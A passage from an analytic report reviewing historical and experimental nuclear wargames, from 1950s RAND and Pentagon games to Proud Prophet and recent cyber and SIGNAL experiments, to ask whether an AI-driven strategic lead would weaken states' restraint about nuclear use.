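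Red's players objected afterwards that they had been bluffing and that the umpires should have given them another chance to avoid an all-out war. Pauly is inclined to believe them, though he grants that it is hard to know because they were speaking in hindsight. If they were telling the truth, the umpires were responsible for the final step, and the game doesn't show that either team would have chosen to destroy the other's homeland.

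The first nuclear shot was different, because Blue chose to fire it. Its players knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and they carried on after Red responded. They evidently hoped both sides would keep the war within Germany. So the prospect of retaliation did not stop a team from making limited use of nuclear weapons when it was losing a conventional battle and its war plan called for them.

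Both BETA games dealt with new deployments of strategic weapons, especially anti-ballistic missile systems. Pauly describes a stalled advance, followed by a misunderstanding about which weapons belonged to the theatre. His account offers no evidence that missile defences made the players bolder by making them feel protected from retaliation.

Two games out of 26 is a small number, and these two are not fully independent because they took place at the same time and concerned the same subject. Pauly would like researchers to rerun the old games with the same scenarios and interventions by control. That would help show whether the Berlin scenario tends to produce nuclear use or this group of players was unusual.

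### Opponents without nuclear weapons

Both cases of nuclear use in the sample involved the Soviet Union, so no team used nuclear weapons against an opponent that had none. This is the most important result for the argument about AI because, if officials had held back only when the enemy could retaliate, they should have been most likely to use nuclear weapons against opponents that couldn't.

SIGMA I-64 is the clearest example. According to the entry for the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Presidential Library Box 30 Withdrawal Sheets*, officials played it in April 1964 to test proposed American strategies for an escalating war in Vietnam. The opponents in the game, North Vietnam and China, had no nuclear weapons at the time, and China did not test its first bomb until that October. Pauly found only practical reasons for restraint in the record.

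In a Vietnam game from around the same time, one player proposed using a single nuclear weapon. The player argued that the Japanese had needed a reason to quit in 1945, and that perhaps the Vietnamese did too. The stenographer recorded that the others laughed. Pauly told the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab that he suspects the speaker was General Curtis LeMay, who took part in a game at about that time, but this can't be confirmed from the transcript because it is anonymous.

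Goddard and Larkin point out that a state which used nuclear weapons on an enemy without them might face retaliation by that enemy's nuclear-armed patron, or make nuclear use more likely in later crises. The Soviet Union supported North Vietnam, so SIGMA I-64 did not entirely remove the danger. But Pauly found no trace of it in the record, which is odd if it restrained the players, because they did give practical reasons for holding back.

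The other difficulty is that players may never have had much reason to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik complains that even Pauly's appendix describes most of the scenarios in only a few words. It calls the first game, POLEX I, a "Poland crisis". It would be striking that nobody used nuclear weapons if that crisis threatened to set off a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but restraint would need no special explanation if it resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, which NATO stayed out of.

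Other Pentagon games from the period show how much the scenario matters. In NU I and II, whose records the Hoover Institution also holds, officials reacted to a private Chinese threat to attack Indian cities with nuclear weapons if India tried to regain Sikkim, then a small Himalayan kingdom. The Americans in that crisis would have been deciding how to protect another country, so their decision not to use nuclear weapons would be much weaker evidence of restraint than the same choice by a team losing a battle for Berlin.

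The number of games is too small to show that officials would never have attacked a helpless opponent. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of the 26 games had involved an enemy without nuclear weapons. Even if the chance of nuclear use had been 26 percent in each, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in all ten. The record is therefore good evidence against the idea that officials would usually have used nuclear weapons when their opponent couldn't retaliate. It can't rule out that they would have done so one time in ten, which would still be alarming in a real crisis.

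### Whether caution grew with Soviet forces

If Soviet retaliation was the main restraint, players should have been boldest in the earliest games. The Soviet Union had almost no missiles that could reach the United States in 1958 and well over a thousand by 1972. Yet in the 1960 game POLEX II, both teams were so cautious that the umpires had to push them towards a military confrontation. The only nuclear use in the games came in 1967, when the Soviet Union was much better able to retaliate.

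This is weak evidence against a simple link between the size of the Soviet arsenal and the caution of American players. Soviet bombers could already threaten American cities in 1958, and shorter-range weapons could devastate Western Europe, so the early players already had much to fear. The scenarios also changed from game to game, and a conventional defeat on the road to Berlin would put more pressure on players than a revolt in a poor country in any year.

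Whether players used nuclear weapons is also too crude a measure to reveal a gradual change. If they never used them in the early games, this measure could not show them becoming more cautious later. A more informative comparison would be how seriously teams considered nuclear options in each period, and how often they rejected them for fear of retaliation. The worries about escalation in EPSILON 72, a late game, fit the idea that this fear grew, but a single passage cannot establish a trend.

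### Stated reasons and real motives

Players in the Pentagon explained their decisions afterwards to colleagues and superiors, and they may not have known their real reasons or been willing to give them. Red's claim to have been bluffing in the BETA game may be true, but a team that had just helped to start a simulated nuclear war might also say this to excuse itself.

Pauly thinks moral reasons in particular may have gone unspoken. He told the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab that someone who believed using nuclear weapons was wrong might have expected this argument to fail with a hard-nosed audience, and might have argued instead that the weapons were unnecessary. Some of the arguments he counted as practical could therefore have had moral motives.

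Ludvik, by contrast, takes the same silence as evidence against a taboo. He argues that policymakers who had really absorbed one would have mentioned it clearly more than two or three times. But a strong taboo might produce very little talk, because people seldom argue about options that nobody raises. Tannenwald, whom Goddard and Larkin quote, describes the taboo as partly a matter of "unthinkingness". The laughter at the lone proposal for Vietnam is consistent with such a taboo, but it is equally consistent with the others thinking the idea militarily absurd.

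Reputational concerns are just as hard to classify. Pauly found that some players did not want their country to become known for turning to nuclear weapons, and others did not want to be known personally for suggesting it. Ludvik counts these concerns, like deterrence and practicality, as calculations of consequences. Goddard and Larkin treat them as evidence that moral norms matter, because a reputation for warmongering is harmful only if other people disapprove of warmongering. Both readings are reasonable, since a player with no moral objection to using nuclear weapons could still fear other people's moral disapproval.

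The distinction between these motives would matter if AI removed the threat of retaliation. A leader who thought nuclear attack was wrong would still have that reason to refrain. A leader who cared only about foreign opinion might stop caring once other states were too weak to respond. Patell and Guest expect promises made before such a lead to lose force in much the same way. Fear of looking reckless to one's own colleagues could last longer, since it doesn't depend on the enemy's strength.

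There is some evidence that players took their decisions seriously. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon official John McNaughton remarked that events showed "how realistic Schelling's games are". Pauly was surprised that so few teams tried nuclear weapons just to see what would happen, even though a loss in a game, as one player put it, was not for keeps. But the dangers were still imagined, and a player could be less afraid than a president with real cities at risk, or could act more cautiously than he felt because he thought a president should.

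### Officials and students

In the 1960s, Stanford undergraduates played games similar to the officials' and were much less cautious. Ludvik considers this one of Pauly's most solid findings and concludes that surveys of the public may be a poor guide to how real decision-makers would act.

Pauly is more cautious about the role of experience, because he has few records of games without officials. One was a Pentagon game for business executives and entertainment industry representatives, including the cartoonist Milton Caniff. The hosts were surprised by how willing these players were to use nuclear weapons. Pauly told the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab that this suggests experience matters, but that one such game is not enough for a firm conclusion.

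If the students and officials faced much the same scenarios, their enemies were equally able to retaliate, so the difference in caution must have come from the players. Officials may have better understood what nuclear weapons do and how easily plans go wrong. In that case, the threat of retaliation still restrained players, but only those who understood it. Officials may also have known more ways to use diplomacy or conventional forces. And they had careers to protect. Unlike a student, an official who proposed a nuclear strike would have to keep working with the other players, who might remember it for years.

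Pauly's evidence can't separate these explanations, but MIT's records might. *EXDET I* (Roos and Whaley, 1964) describes a student-level simulation about deterrence, and the final draft of Bloomfield's report covers both the EXDET games and DETEX. If the scenarios were similar enough, a historian could compare the students' reasons with those of the DETEX players, who rejected nuclear weapons as useless even when the risk was low.

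### Was retaliation necessary or sufficient?

The prospect of retaliation did not always prevent nuclear use against the Soviet Union. In the BETA games, it failed to prevent limited use by a side that was losing. In five other games, it was the only recorded reason for restraint, which Ludvik accepts as evidence that it can be sufficient on its own. That seems plausible, but the players may have had other reasons that they did not give.

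If fear of retaliation were necessary for restraint, players should have used nuclear weapons when they had no reason to fear it. They never used them against opponents who had none, and the DETEX players held back even though the organisers had tried to minimise the risk of retaliation. So this fear was probably not necessary for restraint in many of these scenarios. But no game removed the risk completely, and in some games players may have had nothing to gain from using nuclear weapons.

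Anyone who expects AI to end caution by ending retaliation therefore has to explain what would happen to the other motives for restraint. Practical objections to nuclear strikes would weaken if AI made the strikes more useful, for example by finding hidden missiles for them to destroy, but would grow stronger if AI gave a state other ways to defeat its rivals.

In that second case, however, restraint about nuclear weapons would give the rival little reassurance. Pauly studied why players did not use nuclear weapons, not why they did or did not go to war. The teams in the Vietnam games were already at war. A government that shared all their objections to nuclear weapons could still strike a data centre with conventional missiles or sabotage it with a cyberattack, and only fear of escalation would make it hesitate.

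## RAND's two games of the 1950s and Proud Prophet: why some games went nuclear

In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematics and social science divisions each built a game called the Cold War Game. Players fought nuclear wars several times in the mathematicians' game but never in the social scientists' game. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, the political scientist John Emery argues that fear of retaliation cannot explain the difference, because it should have restrained both groups. He thinks the social scientists' game was realistic enough to make players feel responsible for their decisions. But the games differed in many other ways, and Proud Prophet, a highly realistic Pentagon game of 1983, ended in a global nuclear war.

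### The mathematicians' game

Olaf Helmer, Alexander Mood and their colleagues hoped to develop a game that could test Cold War strategies scientifically. Helmer wanted experts to use their judgment when setting up the model but not when playing the game. He described a player as something like an analogue computer that receives stimuli from the game and produces strategic decisions.

The players jointly managed nineteen countries, and each represented a centre of power rather than one country. They traded five commodities, negotiated alliances and could use underground groups to organise strikes or overthrow governments. They could also acquire foreign bases and fight conventional or atomic wars. Chips and pegs on a board showed each player's decisions to the others. The only political scientist among the players complained that the game allowed no real political action.

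A hydrogen bomb attack caused fixed losses, which Emery reproduces from a 1955 guide to military moves.

| Circumstances of the attack | Capital lost | Population lost | Military forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: nobody has hit the attacker yet that year, and nobody hit the target the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Level 2: otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Level 3: all cases | 60% | 40% | 30% |

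If a country suffered several attacks in a year, only the most damaging one counted.

In one early game, the United States and the Soviet Union began with hydrogen bombings, and the third player, an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries. The final game covered about two years and stopped when atomic war broke out. RAND recorded the play, but when Emery visited the archive, it no longer had a machine that could run the 1954 recordings. Emery acknowledges that nobody knows for certain why the players were so ready to use nuclear weapons. They may not have taken the game seriously, or they may have been testing its limits, but he gives most weight to how abstract the game was.

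### The social scientists' game

Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues designed their own game because they thought the mathematicians had ignored culture, psychology and politics. They ran it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Thirteen people, including three senior State Department officers, spent almost all their working time on the last round, which took a month.

Teams played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. As in the later MIT games, they submitted written moves, and referees could reject implausible ones. The referees sometimes leaked true or false information about a team's secret moves. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controlled, such as famines and the deaths of important people. No move had a fixed payoff. Joseph Goldsen, one of the designers, thought that even judging the results was very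 hard, since apparent defeats can turn out to be beneficial.

In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) considered the game useful for education and for trying out a strategy before it was used in reality. W. P. Davison, who worked with them at RAND, wrote in 1958 that players felt a "sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in the classroom or in print usually became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

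### Does realism explain the difference?

Davison's observation is the best evidence for Emery's argument because it compares the same people in two settings. The Soviet arsenal was no smaller when they wrote articles than when they played, so something about the game must have made them more careful. But it may only have made the danger of retaliation more vivid. Emery believes that players also felt for the people their decisions would have killed. That is plausible, but Davison wrote only of the "awful consequences" of a bad move, which could include the destruction of one's own country.

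The comparison between the two games is weaker evidence, partly because the mathematicians' rules rewarded attacking first, which built Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack into the scoring. At levels 1 and 2, a first strike destroyed half of the victim's capital, while the victim's reply destroyed only 30 percent of the attacker's. A player who cared only about its own capital and assumed that any victim would reply could expect to keep 70 percent by striking first. Waiting would leave it with 100 percent if the rival stayed peaceful and 50 percent if the rival attacked, so striking first was better if the player thought an attack more than 60 percent likely. If the player also valued damage to the rival half as much as avoiding equal damage to itself, the threshold fell to about 14 percent.

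The scoring can't be the whole explanation. At level 3, going first brought no advantage, though it is unclear from the surviving papers when that level applied. The minutes that mention the hydrogen bombings date from May 1954, so those players may also have been using different rules. They played poorly even for ruthless power-seekers, because they left themselves open to occupation by the third player. That fits Emery's suggestion that some players were not taking the game seriously.

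The players in the social scientists' game were also less tempted to use nuclear weapons. The rules required the Soviet team to act as it thought the real Soviet government would, and the team chose to modernise its forces while pursuing a peaceful foreign policy. This divided NATO, whose members became reluctant to spend more on defence, but it gave nobody a reason to fire a nuclear weapon. If a team had tried to start the game with a hydrogen bomb attack, the referees could have rejected the move as unrealistic.

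Emery's claim that deterrence theory predicts restraint in both games is also doubtful. The mathematicians' rules made a reply much weaker than the first blow, and both real superpowers in 1955 relied on vulnerable bombers of the kind that worried Wohlstetter. Under those conditions, deterrence theory predicts some temptation to strike first. Emery also cites Zagare and Marc Kilgour's view that threats of nuclear retaliation are not credible. If they are right, deterrence theory does not predict restraint in either game.

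The social scientists' result is more interesting because their players held back at a time when real nuclear forces were insecure and retaliation was far from assured. But the players still had much to fear from atomic war, as they became increasingly aware of the huge casualties it would cause in Europe, which Soviet weapons could easily reach even if most of the United States was out of range.

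### Proud Prophet

By 1983, mutual vulnerability was much more firmly established. Papers for President Reagan's first full briefing on nuclear war plans, in February 1982, predicted up to 80 million American losses from a Soviet attack, according to History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*. The Soviet Union was just as exposed to American retaliation. Less than a fifth of the American weapons that could reach it were on land-based missiles, and thousands on submarines and bombers would have survived a first strike (Michaels 2024, *Politically unthinkable*).

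The Pentagon has declassified its report on Proud Prophet but blacked out much of it. Jones (2026), a fellow of the US Army War College, reconstructs the game in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*. He relies mainly on an interview with Phillip Karber, who helped create and run the game; a book by Paul Bracken, its chronicler; and an article by the journalist William Langewiesche.

Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department played Proud Prophet around the clock for twelve days, spread over seven weeks. Schelling had proposed the game and directed the control team. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the final American decisions through stand-ins. Weinberger had worried that players would behave differently if they knew he was involved, or that the Soviet Union would find out. The American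 team followed NATO doctrine and a realistic version of the US nuclear war plan. According to the Hoover Institution's archive entry, the designers also worked issues of interest to Weinberger into the scenario.

According to Karber and Langewiesche, the game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. Soviet and allied forces then invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited attack with low-yield nuclear artillery. The Soviet team replied in kind, and the front stabilised. Both sides still went on to use longer-range weapons against ports, bridges and other targets across Europe. They explained their actions over a hotline, but neither side trusted the other.

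They next used strategic nuclear weapons against military targets, and these strikes also damaged cities. Western Europe and Poland were in ruins, while the continental United States and most of the European Soviet Union were untouched. Weinberger then ordered the last stage of NATO's doctrine, a massive nuclear attack on military, urban and industrial targets. About half a billion people died in the game.

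Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024), a commentary on Langewiesche's article, finds the rapid escalation unsurprising because nuclear weapons leave no room for subtle strategy. Yet the two sides had a chance to stop after the first exchange, when the front was stable. American planners had expected the Soviet side to accept a ceasefire after limited nuclear strikes, but it did not. According to the declassified report, signals that seemed simple and clear to one side were hard for the other to understand. Karber describes the Soviet response as massive retaliation, but in Jones's account, the Soviet team first replied in kind and Weinberger ordered the all-out attack.

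The game's effect on policy is much less certain. Bracken writes that Weinberger and Vessey immediately dropped many strategic concepts that they found irresponsible or beyond American capabilities, including launching missiles on warning of an attack and using nuclear weapons early in a war. Bracken is the only source for this claim, since the redacted report does not give the game's findings or their policy implications.

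If Bracken is right, Weinberger changed his mind considerably. In March 1982 he had signed defence guidance that embraced protracted nuclear war, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* recounts. But in November 1983, five months after Proud Prophet began, NATO still used the idea of stopping an invasion with a limited nuclear strike in the scenario for Able Archer 83, an exercise in releasing nuclear weapons. The limited strike failed in that scenario too, and commanders moved on to wider nuclear use, according to the National Security Archive.

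### How players escalated despite mutual vulnerability

Proud Prophet's players faced far more certain retaliation than the players in either RAND game, yet they caused the worst outcome. Their game was also highly realistic and involved the officials who would have advised the president in a real war. So neither assured retaliation nor realism reliably prevents nuclear use.

Mutual vulnerability may still have had some effect, since nobody in Proud Prophet decided at the start to exchange American cities for Soviet ones. The American team began with small weapons because it was losing a conventional war and hoped that the enemy would stop, much as the Blue team did in the BETA game over Berlin. Mutual vulnerability restrains a side less when it is already losing a war than when it is at peace, because holding back also has serious consequences and the next step may not seem likely to bring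 full retaliation. By the time the danger was obvious in Proud Prophet, much of Europe had already been destroyed.

A feeling of responsibility may also come too late. After one of the games that went nuclear in Pauly's study, a participant called it "sobering and disturbing" that a handful of men could decide the fate of hundreds of millions.

Emotion can even push players towards escalation. *Game Changer*, the first chapter of Bracken's book, describes a composite of several games about a nuclear-armed Iran. The Israeli team was unusually cautious at first and pulled its ships back from the Lebanese coast, because losing one would have forced it to escalate. As rocket attacks continued, it considered a nuclear explosion high above Tehran and put two missiles on alert where American satellites would photograph them. Players became frightened and angry, even during coffee breaks. Bracken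 thinks this emotional involvement makes games more realistic. His composite is weak evidence, though, because it comes from one observer and does not separate what happened in each game.

### The political obstacles that scenarios leave out

Michaels argues that people who write nuclear scenarios usually assume that leaders decide to use nuclear weapons, because they want to study what happens next. He would require them to justify that decision politically by showing why nuclear weapons would serve the political goal better than other means, and what extreme circumstances would end the long record of non-use. He would also have them identify who gives the order and when, and show that those leaders understand how much it would change international politics.

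Schelling knew this standard was hard to meet. When he designed games about the 1961 Berlin crisis, he struggled to invent a believable path to nuclear war that did not require foolish decisions on both sides. Carl Kaysen, who took part, recalled that whatever new information Schelling introduced, the players "damped it down". Michaels adds that when players did use nuclear weapons in wargames, the designers had often stretched the scenario to suit a client. One of his sources is Harvey DeWeerd, who was on the Western European team in RAND's social science game.

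Michaels's main example is a scenario that American strategists used for decades to argue for new weapons. In it, the Soviet Union destroys American missiles in their silos, bombers on the ground and submarines in port, then threatens to attack American cities unless Washington accepts a ceasefire. Critics replied that too many American weapons would survive. Michaels agrees but thinks they neglected the simpler question of what Moscow would gain. Some strategists suggested that Moscow would demand an American withdrawal from Europe, but they did not explain how killing millions of Americans would persuade Washington to agree.

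In 1977, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had advised the players in RAND's social science game, gave a panel of experts a version in which Soviet leaders had a clearer motive to attack. They feared an American first strike and could launch a largely successful one of their own. The panel still concluded that the Soviets would not attack, partly because they could not be sure how much damage even a limited, disorganised American reply would do. These were American guesses about Soviet leaders, but they suggest that a first strike might not be attractive unless it removed almost all risk of retaliation, rather than just most of it.

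Proud Prophet passes part of Michaels's test. NATO was losing ground, its doctrine provided for nuclear use, and Weinberger made a clear decision to fire. But in a real war the decision would have belonged to the president, and allied governments would have tried to influence it. William Kaufmann, an American strategist who worked on planning for Berlin, recalled that nobody on the allied side in Schelling's games was ever willing to do anything. Jones and the Hoover Institution list only American organisations as taking part in Proud Prophet. Jones mentions no political aim that the final attack could have achieved.

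An unlikely scenario can still come true. Kahn once asked colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, and they found it too implausible. Michaels answers that analysts should start from how states have behaved and explain any departure. That is reasonable, but since 1945 no two nuclear powers have fought a conventional war on the scale of the one in Proud Prophet, so history offers little evidence of what leaders would do if they were losing one.

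A government that expected a rival's AI to bring permanent dominance might have the kind of new motive that Michaels asks for. But Proud Prophet suggests a more plausible route to nuclear war than a deliberate first strike. The government might attack a data centre with conventional weapons, wrongly expecting its rival to stop after a limited reply.

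## Experiments: what players do when they can disable the other side's arsenal

The Pentagon ran games like Proud Prophet only once each, so they cannot show what the same players would have done if retaliation had been less certain. An experiment can, by giving many teams the same crisis and changing one feature of it. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the closest test of weakened mutual vulnerability. They gave some teams a cyber weapon that could stop a rival from launching its nuclear weapons, and warned others that the rival had such a weapon against them. Having the cyber weapon encouraged teams to attack the rival's forces, and a few went on to use nuclear weapons. The warning did not prompt teams to use nuclear weapons.

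### A crisis with a cyber weapon

Between 2018 and 2020, 580 people played in 115 teams at sites including the US Naval War College, Stanford University and Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. More than half of the players had at least fifteen years of professional experience, but only 16 percent claimed nuclear expertise. Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which was as strong as its nuclear-armed neighbour, "Other State".

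Teams faced two crises. In the milder one, Other State stirred up an uprising in a border region of Our State, declared the region its own and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the severe one, which 97 teams played, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Each team wrote a plan, choosing from sixteen kinds of action, and each player then separately answered questions about their reasons. There was no opposing team or umpire, so the plans never took effect.

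Each team was randomly assigned a cyber weapon against Other State's nuclear command system (the network through which leaders control their nuclear forces), a weakness in its own system, both or neither. Teams with the weapon read that it was highly likely to cut off Other State's ability to launch, but that it was unclear how long the effect would last or how long the weapon would remain usable. Teams with the weakness read an almost identical description of Other State's weapon, and learned that it was unclear how to fix the problem.

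| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert (milder crisis) | Attacked the rival's command system (severe crisis) | Used nuclear weapons (severe crisis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Both | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | just over 30%, combined with the row below | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | just over 30%, combined with the row above | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the milder crisis. In the severe one, the percentages imply that about eight teams did, all of them among the 50 that had the cyber weapon. If the weapon had made no difference, the chance that all eight would be in that group is about 0.4 percent. The gap between 21 and 11 percent is much less reliable, because it is based on five teams against three.

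### Fear and confidence

No team's plan gave fear of losing control of its arsenal as a reason for using nuclear weapons, though many strategists worry that this fear will lead a state to fire early. Among players whose team had a vulnerable arsenal but could not disable the other side's, 60 percent in the milder crisis and 48 percent in the severe one said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use.

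Some players held back because they doubted that their weapons would work. "We didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit," one player wrote. The game did not test the different situation of a government that can still fire today but expects to lose that ability next year.

Many vulnerable teams also took a less obvious risk by giving lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or handing the decision to an automatic system, so that a cyber attack could not prevent retaliation. One team told its commanders to launch if the enemy either used nuclear weapons or successfully attacked the command system. Most teams with the cyber weapon used it in the severe crisis, so if one of them had faced a team with such orders, an attack meant to prevent nuclear war could have started one. The experiment couldn't show this because no team played against a live opponent.

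Players most often said they used the cyber weapon to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many also thought it less likely to cause escalation than other weapons, because it was covert. But it often encouraged them to attack in other ways as well. In the severe crisis, 43 teams wrote plans that explicitly described attacking Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyber weapon alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes or special forces raids, and four did not use it. One team intended to shut down the command system, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake its territory and force a surrender.

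Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. The weapon had a high stated probability of success, so relying on it was not obviously overconfident, but other evidence supports their view. Just over 30 percent of the teams without the cyber weapon included one in their plans, although they hadn't been told that they had one or that it would work. Some teams with the weakness planned to repair it, despite being told that they didn't know how. Players apparently trusted cyber attacks more when they were the ones using them.

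In the severe crisis, however, it is hard to tell whether teams acted out of confidence or fear. Every team had just been invaded by a state that was considering nuclear use, so teams may have used the cyber weapon against that state's arsenal because they feared it would strike first. One team that had the weapon but was also vulnerable to it explained that it had to assume its own system was compromised, and would attack the rival's to buy time.

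### What a state with an AI lead might do

About 42 of the 50 teams with the cyber weapon did not use nuclear weapons, even though they had good reason to think they could block retaliation for a while. This restraint fits Pauly's records of games against opponents without nuclear weapons. One player who pushed for nuclear use reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive". But nearly nine in ten of these teams attacked the rival's command system. A government confident in its AI lead might do the same, believing this was a safe alternative to nuclear war, while its rival interpreted the attack as the start of one.

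The cyber weapon never disabled anything, so the teams acted on what they believed about it. A government might likewise act on an untested AI capability, whether or not AI could disable a nuclear command system. Schneider and colleagues made their weapon stronger than a real one would probably be. A cyber attack would work that well only against a highly centralised system with few backups. Their results are most relevant to a government that believes its AI can disable even a decentralised system with many backups.

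The cyber weapon might also stop working at any time, which gave players a reason to use it quickly. A government that expected its AI lead to last could wait, or threaten an attack to win concessions. But the lead might also give it many more ways to attack. The two states in the game were otherwise equal. When the researchers asked how plans would change against a stronger or weaker rival, at least 40 percent of respondents in each case said they would have used more cyber operations.

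The comparison is weaker still for the state that is behind. Teams with only the weakness faced a danger in the current crisis, but nobody told them that their rival would soon dominate them permanently. Their restraint is encouraging, but it does not show that a government would stay calm if it expected its second-strike force to become useless and thought it could still prevent this.

### SIGNAL and smaller nuclear weapons

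Disabling a rival's command system reduces one drawback of attacking, the chance of retaliation. Lower-yield nuclear weapons reduce another, the damage around the target. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) tested whether such weapons make nuclear use more likely, using an online game called SIGNAL (Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands).

Three players each run a fictional country on a map of hexagons for five rounds. They score points for building infrastructure, gathering resources and keeping their home territory. Two of the countries have nuclear weapons. Before acting, players mark where they might strike and signal whether they are preparing a nuclear, conventional or economic move, though they can bluff.

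In 209 games, the nuclear players had only high-yield weapons, each of which permanently destroyed six hexagons. In another 216, they also had "tailored" weapons. One was a precise low-yield weapon that destroyed a single hexagon, and the other disabled infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

Players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of games, whether or not they had tailored nuclear weapons. Reddie and Goldblum estimated that having the tailored weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 2 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the estimate is imprecise. If the rate of nuclear use is 73 percent without tailored weapons, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 64 to 81 percent with them.

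Players also knew that the fifth round was the last, the kind of information Schelling withheld in his own games. Excluding each game's final round lowers the share of games with nuclear use to about 61 percent without tailored weapons and 66 percent with them, a difference that could also be chance. Most games therefore included nuclear use before the final round, when players still had to face the consequences.

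The rules largely explain why. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) write in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that a nuclear attack took about as many resources as other military action. The designers imposed no special penalty because they wanted players to develop their own norms. Some players ignored the goals and used nuclear weapons at random. Players could retaliate, but the other side stood to lose only hexagons and perhaps the game, far less than losing real cities. As in the RAND mathematicians' game of the 1950s, mutual vulnerability was too mild to test whether fear of destruction restrains people.

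The tailored weapons had a clearer effect in a survey of 208 people. Respondents advised a fictional leader through a crisis in which a rival planned a military base nearby, an unknown attacker launched a cyber attack, and a nuclear threat followed. About a third of those with only high-yield weapons recommended nuclear use at some point, compared with more than 60 percent of those who also had tailored ones. When tailored weapons were available, recommendations to use high-yield weapons fell from about 33 to 20 percent, so some people were substituting the smaller weapons.

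Part of the increase may have occurred because people could recommend several actions, and those with tailored weapons had more nuclear options to select. Far fewer people made nuclear use their top recommendation, about 9 percent without tailored weapons and 15 percent with them, and this difference could be due to chance.

The survey therefore gives some support to the idea that a lower cost makes nuclear use more acceptable. The game neither confirms nor refutes this, because the cost of nuclear attacks was already low. The two nuclear states had the same weapons in both comparisons, so neither comparison shows what a state would do if only it could attack at low cost.

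### Military effectiveness and public support

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about strikes on critical targets and varied how well nuclear weapons would work compared with conventional ones. Support for nuclear use was much higher when nuclear weapons were more effective. Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), a summary of an early version, reported that a small majority preferred the nuclear option when it was more likely to succeed, and that this preference grew with the size of its advantage.

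Those who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies, which Pauly's players rarely mentioned. This worry is a delayed form of the fear of retaliation, and it would weaken if a government believed its AI lead would protect it indefinitely.

A writer in Lawfare found that between 37 and 54 percent of respondents in the United States and India supported nuclear strikes in scenarios where none of the targets had nuclear weapons. The officials Pauly studied never used nuclear weapons against such opponents, so the public's answers probably overstate how willing officials would be to use them.

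Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports an experiment in which public support made British parliamentarians and British and American government employees more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a state without nuclear weapons.

The public considers the type of weapon as well as its effectiveness. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 Americans to judge military strikes that varied randomly in weapon, expected civilian deaths and chance of success. Casualties mattered most, but when the other features were equal, people preferred cyber attacks to every other weapon and liked nuclear weapons least. They often chose a strike that used a weapon they preferred, even when the alternative was more effective or less deadly.

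This makes a purely practical view of public opinion less convincing. It also suggests that the public would object least to the method most teams chose in the cyber experiment. A leader who wanted to hack a rival's arsenal to disable it might face little public opposition, even if the attack carried a serious risk of nuclear war.

### Confidence in a larger arsenal

Two exercises on a war over Taiwan offer less controlled evidence of overconfidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, ran them in the summer of 2022, with a Blue team playing the United States and a Red team playing China. Red had about 700 nuclear warheads in the first exercise, set in 2027, and more than 1,000 in the second, set in 2030. According to CNAS's *Avoiding the Brink* (2023), many Blue players placed "undue faith" in America's larger arsenal and its secure second-strike force,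 and had trouble believing that Red would use nuclear weapons first. In one exercise, after Blue attacked the Chinese mainland, Red used a low-yield nuclear weapon against Guam, an American territory.

Blue's advantage was only numerical, since both sides could still retaliate. Its players nevertheless expected that advantage to deter limited nuclear use, and an AI lead could encourage similar confidence. Red, the weaker side, was overconfident too. It was willing to consider a limited strike because it assumed Blue would not respond with nuclear weapons. Red also had what Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report*, quoting CNAS, calls "a secure second-strike capability", which gave it more room to make threats.

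CNAS designed the exercises to isolate the effect of China's arsenal, but one run with each arsenal cannot separate that effect from the players' personalities or from chance. Keay and Peters (*Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, 2026) found in a single Heritage Foundation exercise that China's advantage in shorter-range and smaller nuclear weapons did limit its opponent's options. The two findings are compatible if a state's total number of warheads matters less than whether it has a suitable response to a limited strike.

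### Volunteers and low stakes

In the cyber experiment, teams used nuclear weapons in none of the milder crises and about a tenth of the severe ones. Players used them in nearly three quarters of SIGNAL games. These rates depend too heavily on the rules, the scenario and the players to predict how often real governments would use nuclear weapons.

Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more useful, because careless or aggressive players should be about equally common in each. But the difference between groups may be larger or smaller when the stakes are real. A president who could lose several cities might trust a cyber weapon far less than a volunteer does, and might ask specialists to check every assumption behind it. Schneider and colleagues report that nuclear and cyber experts were among those who used the weapon, but they leave the effect of expertise to future research.

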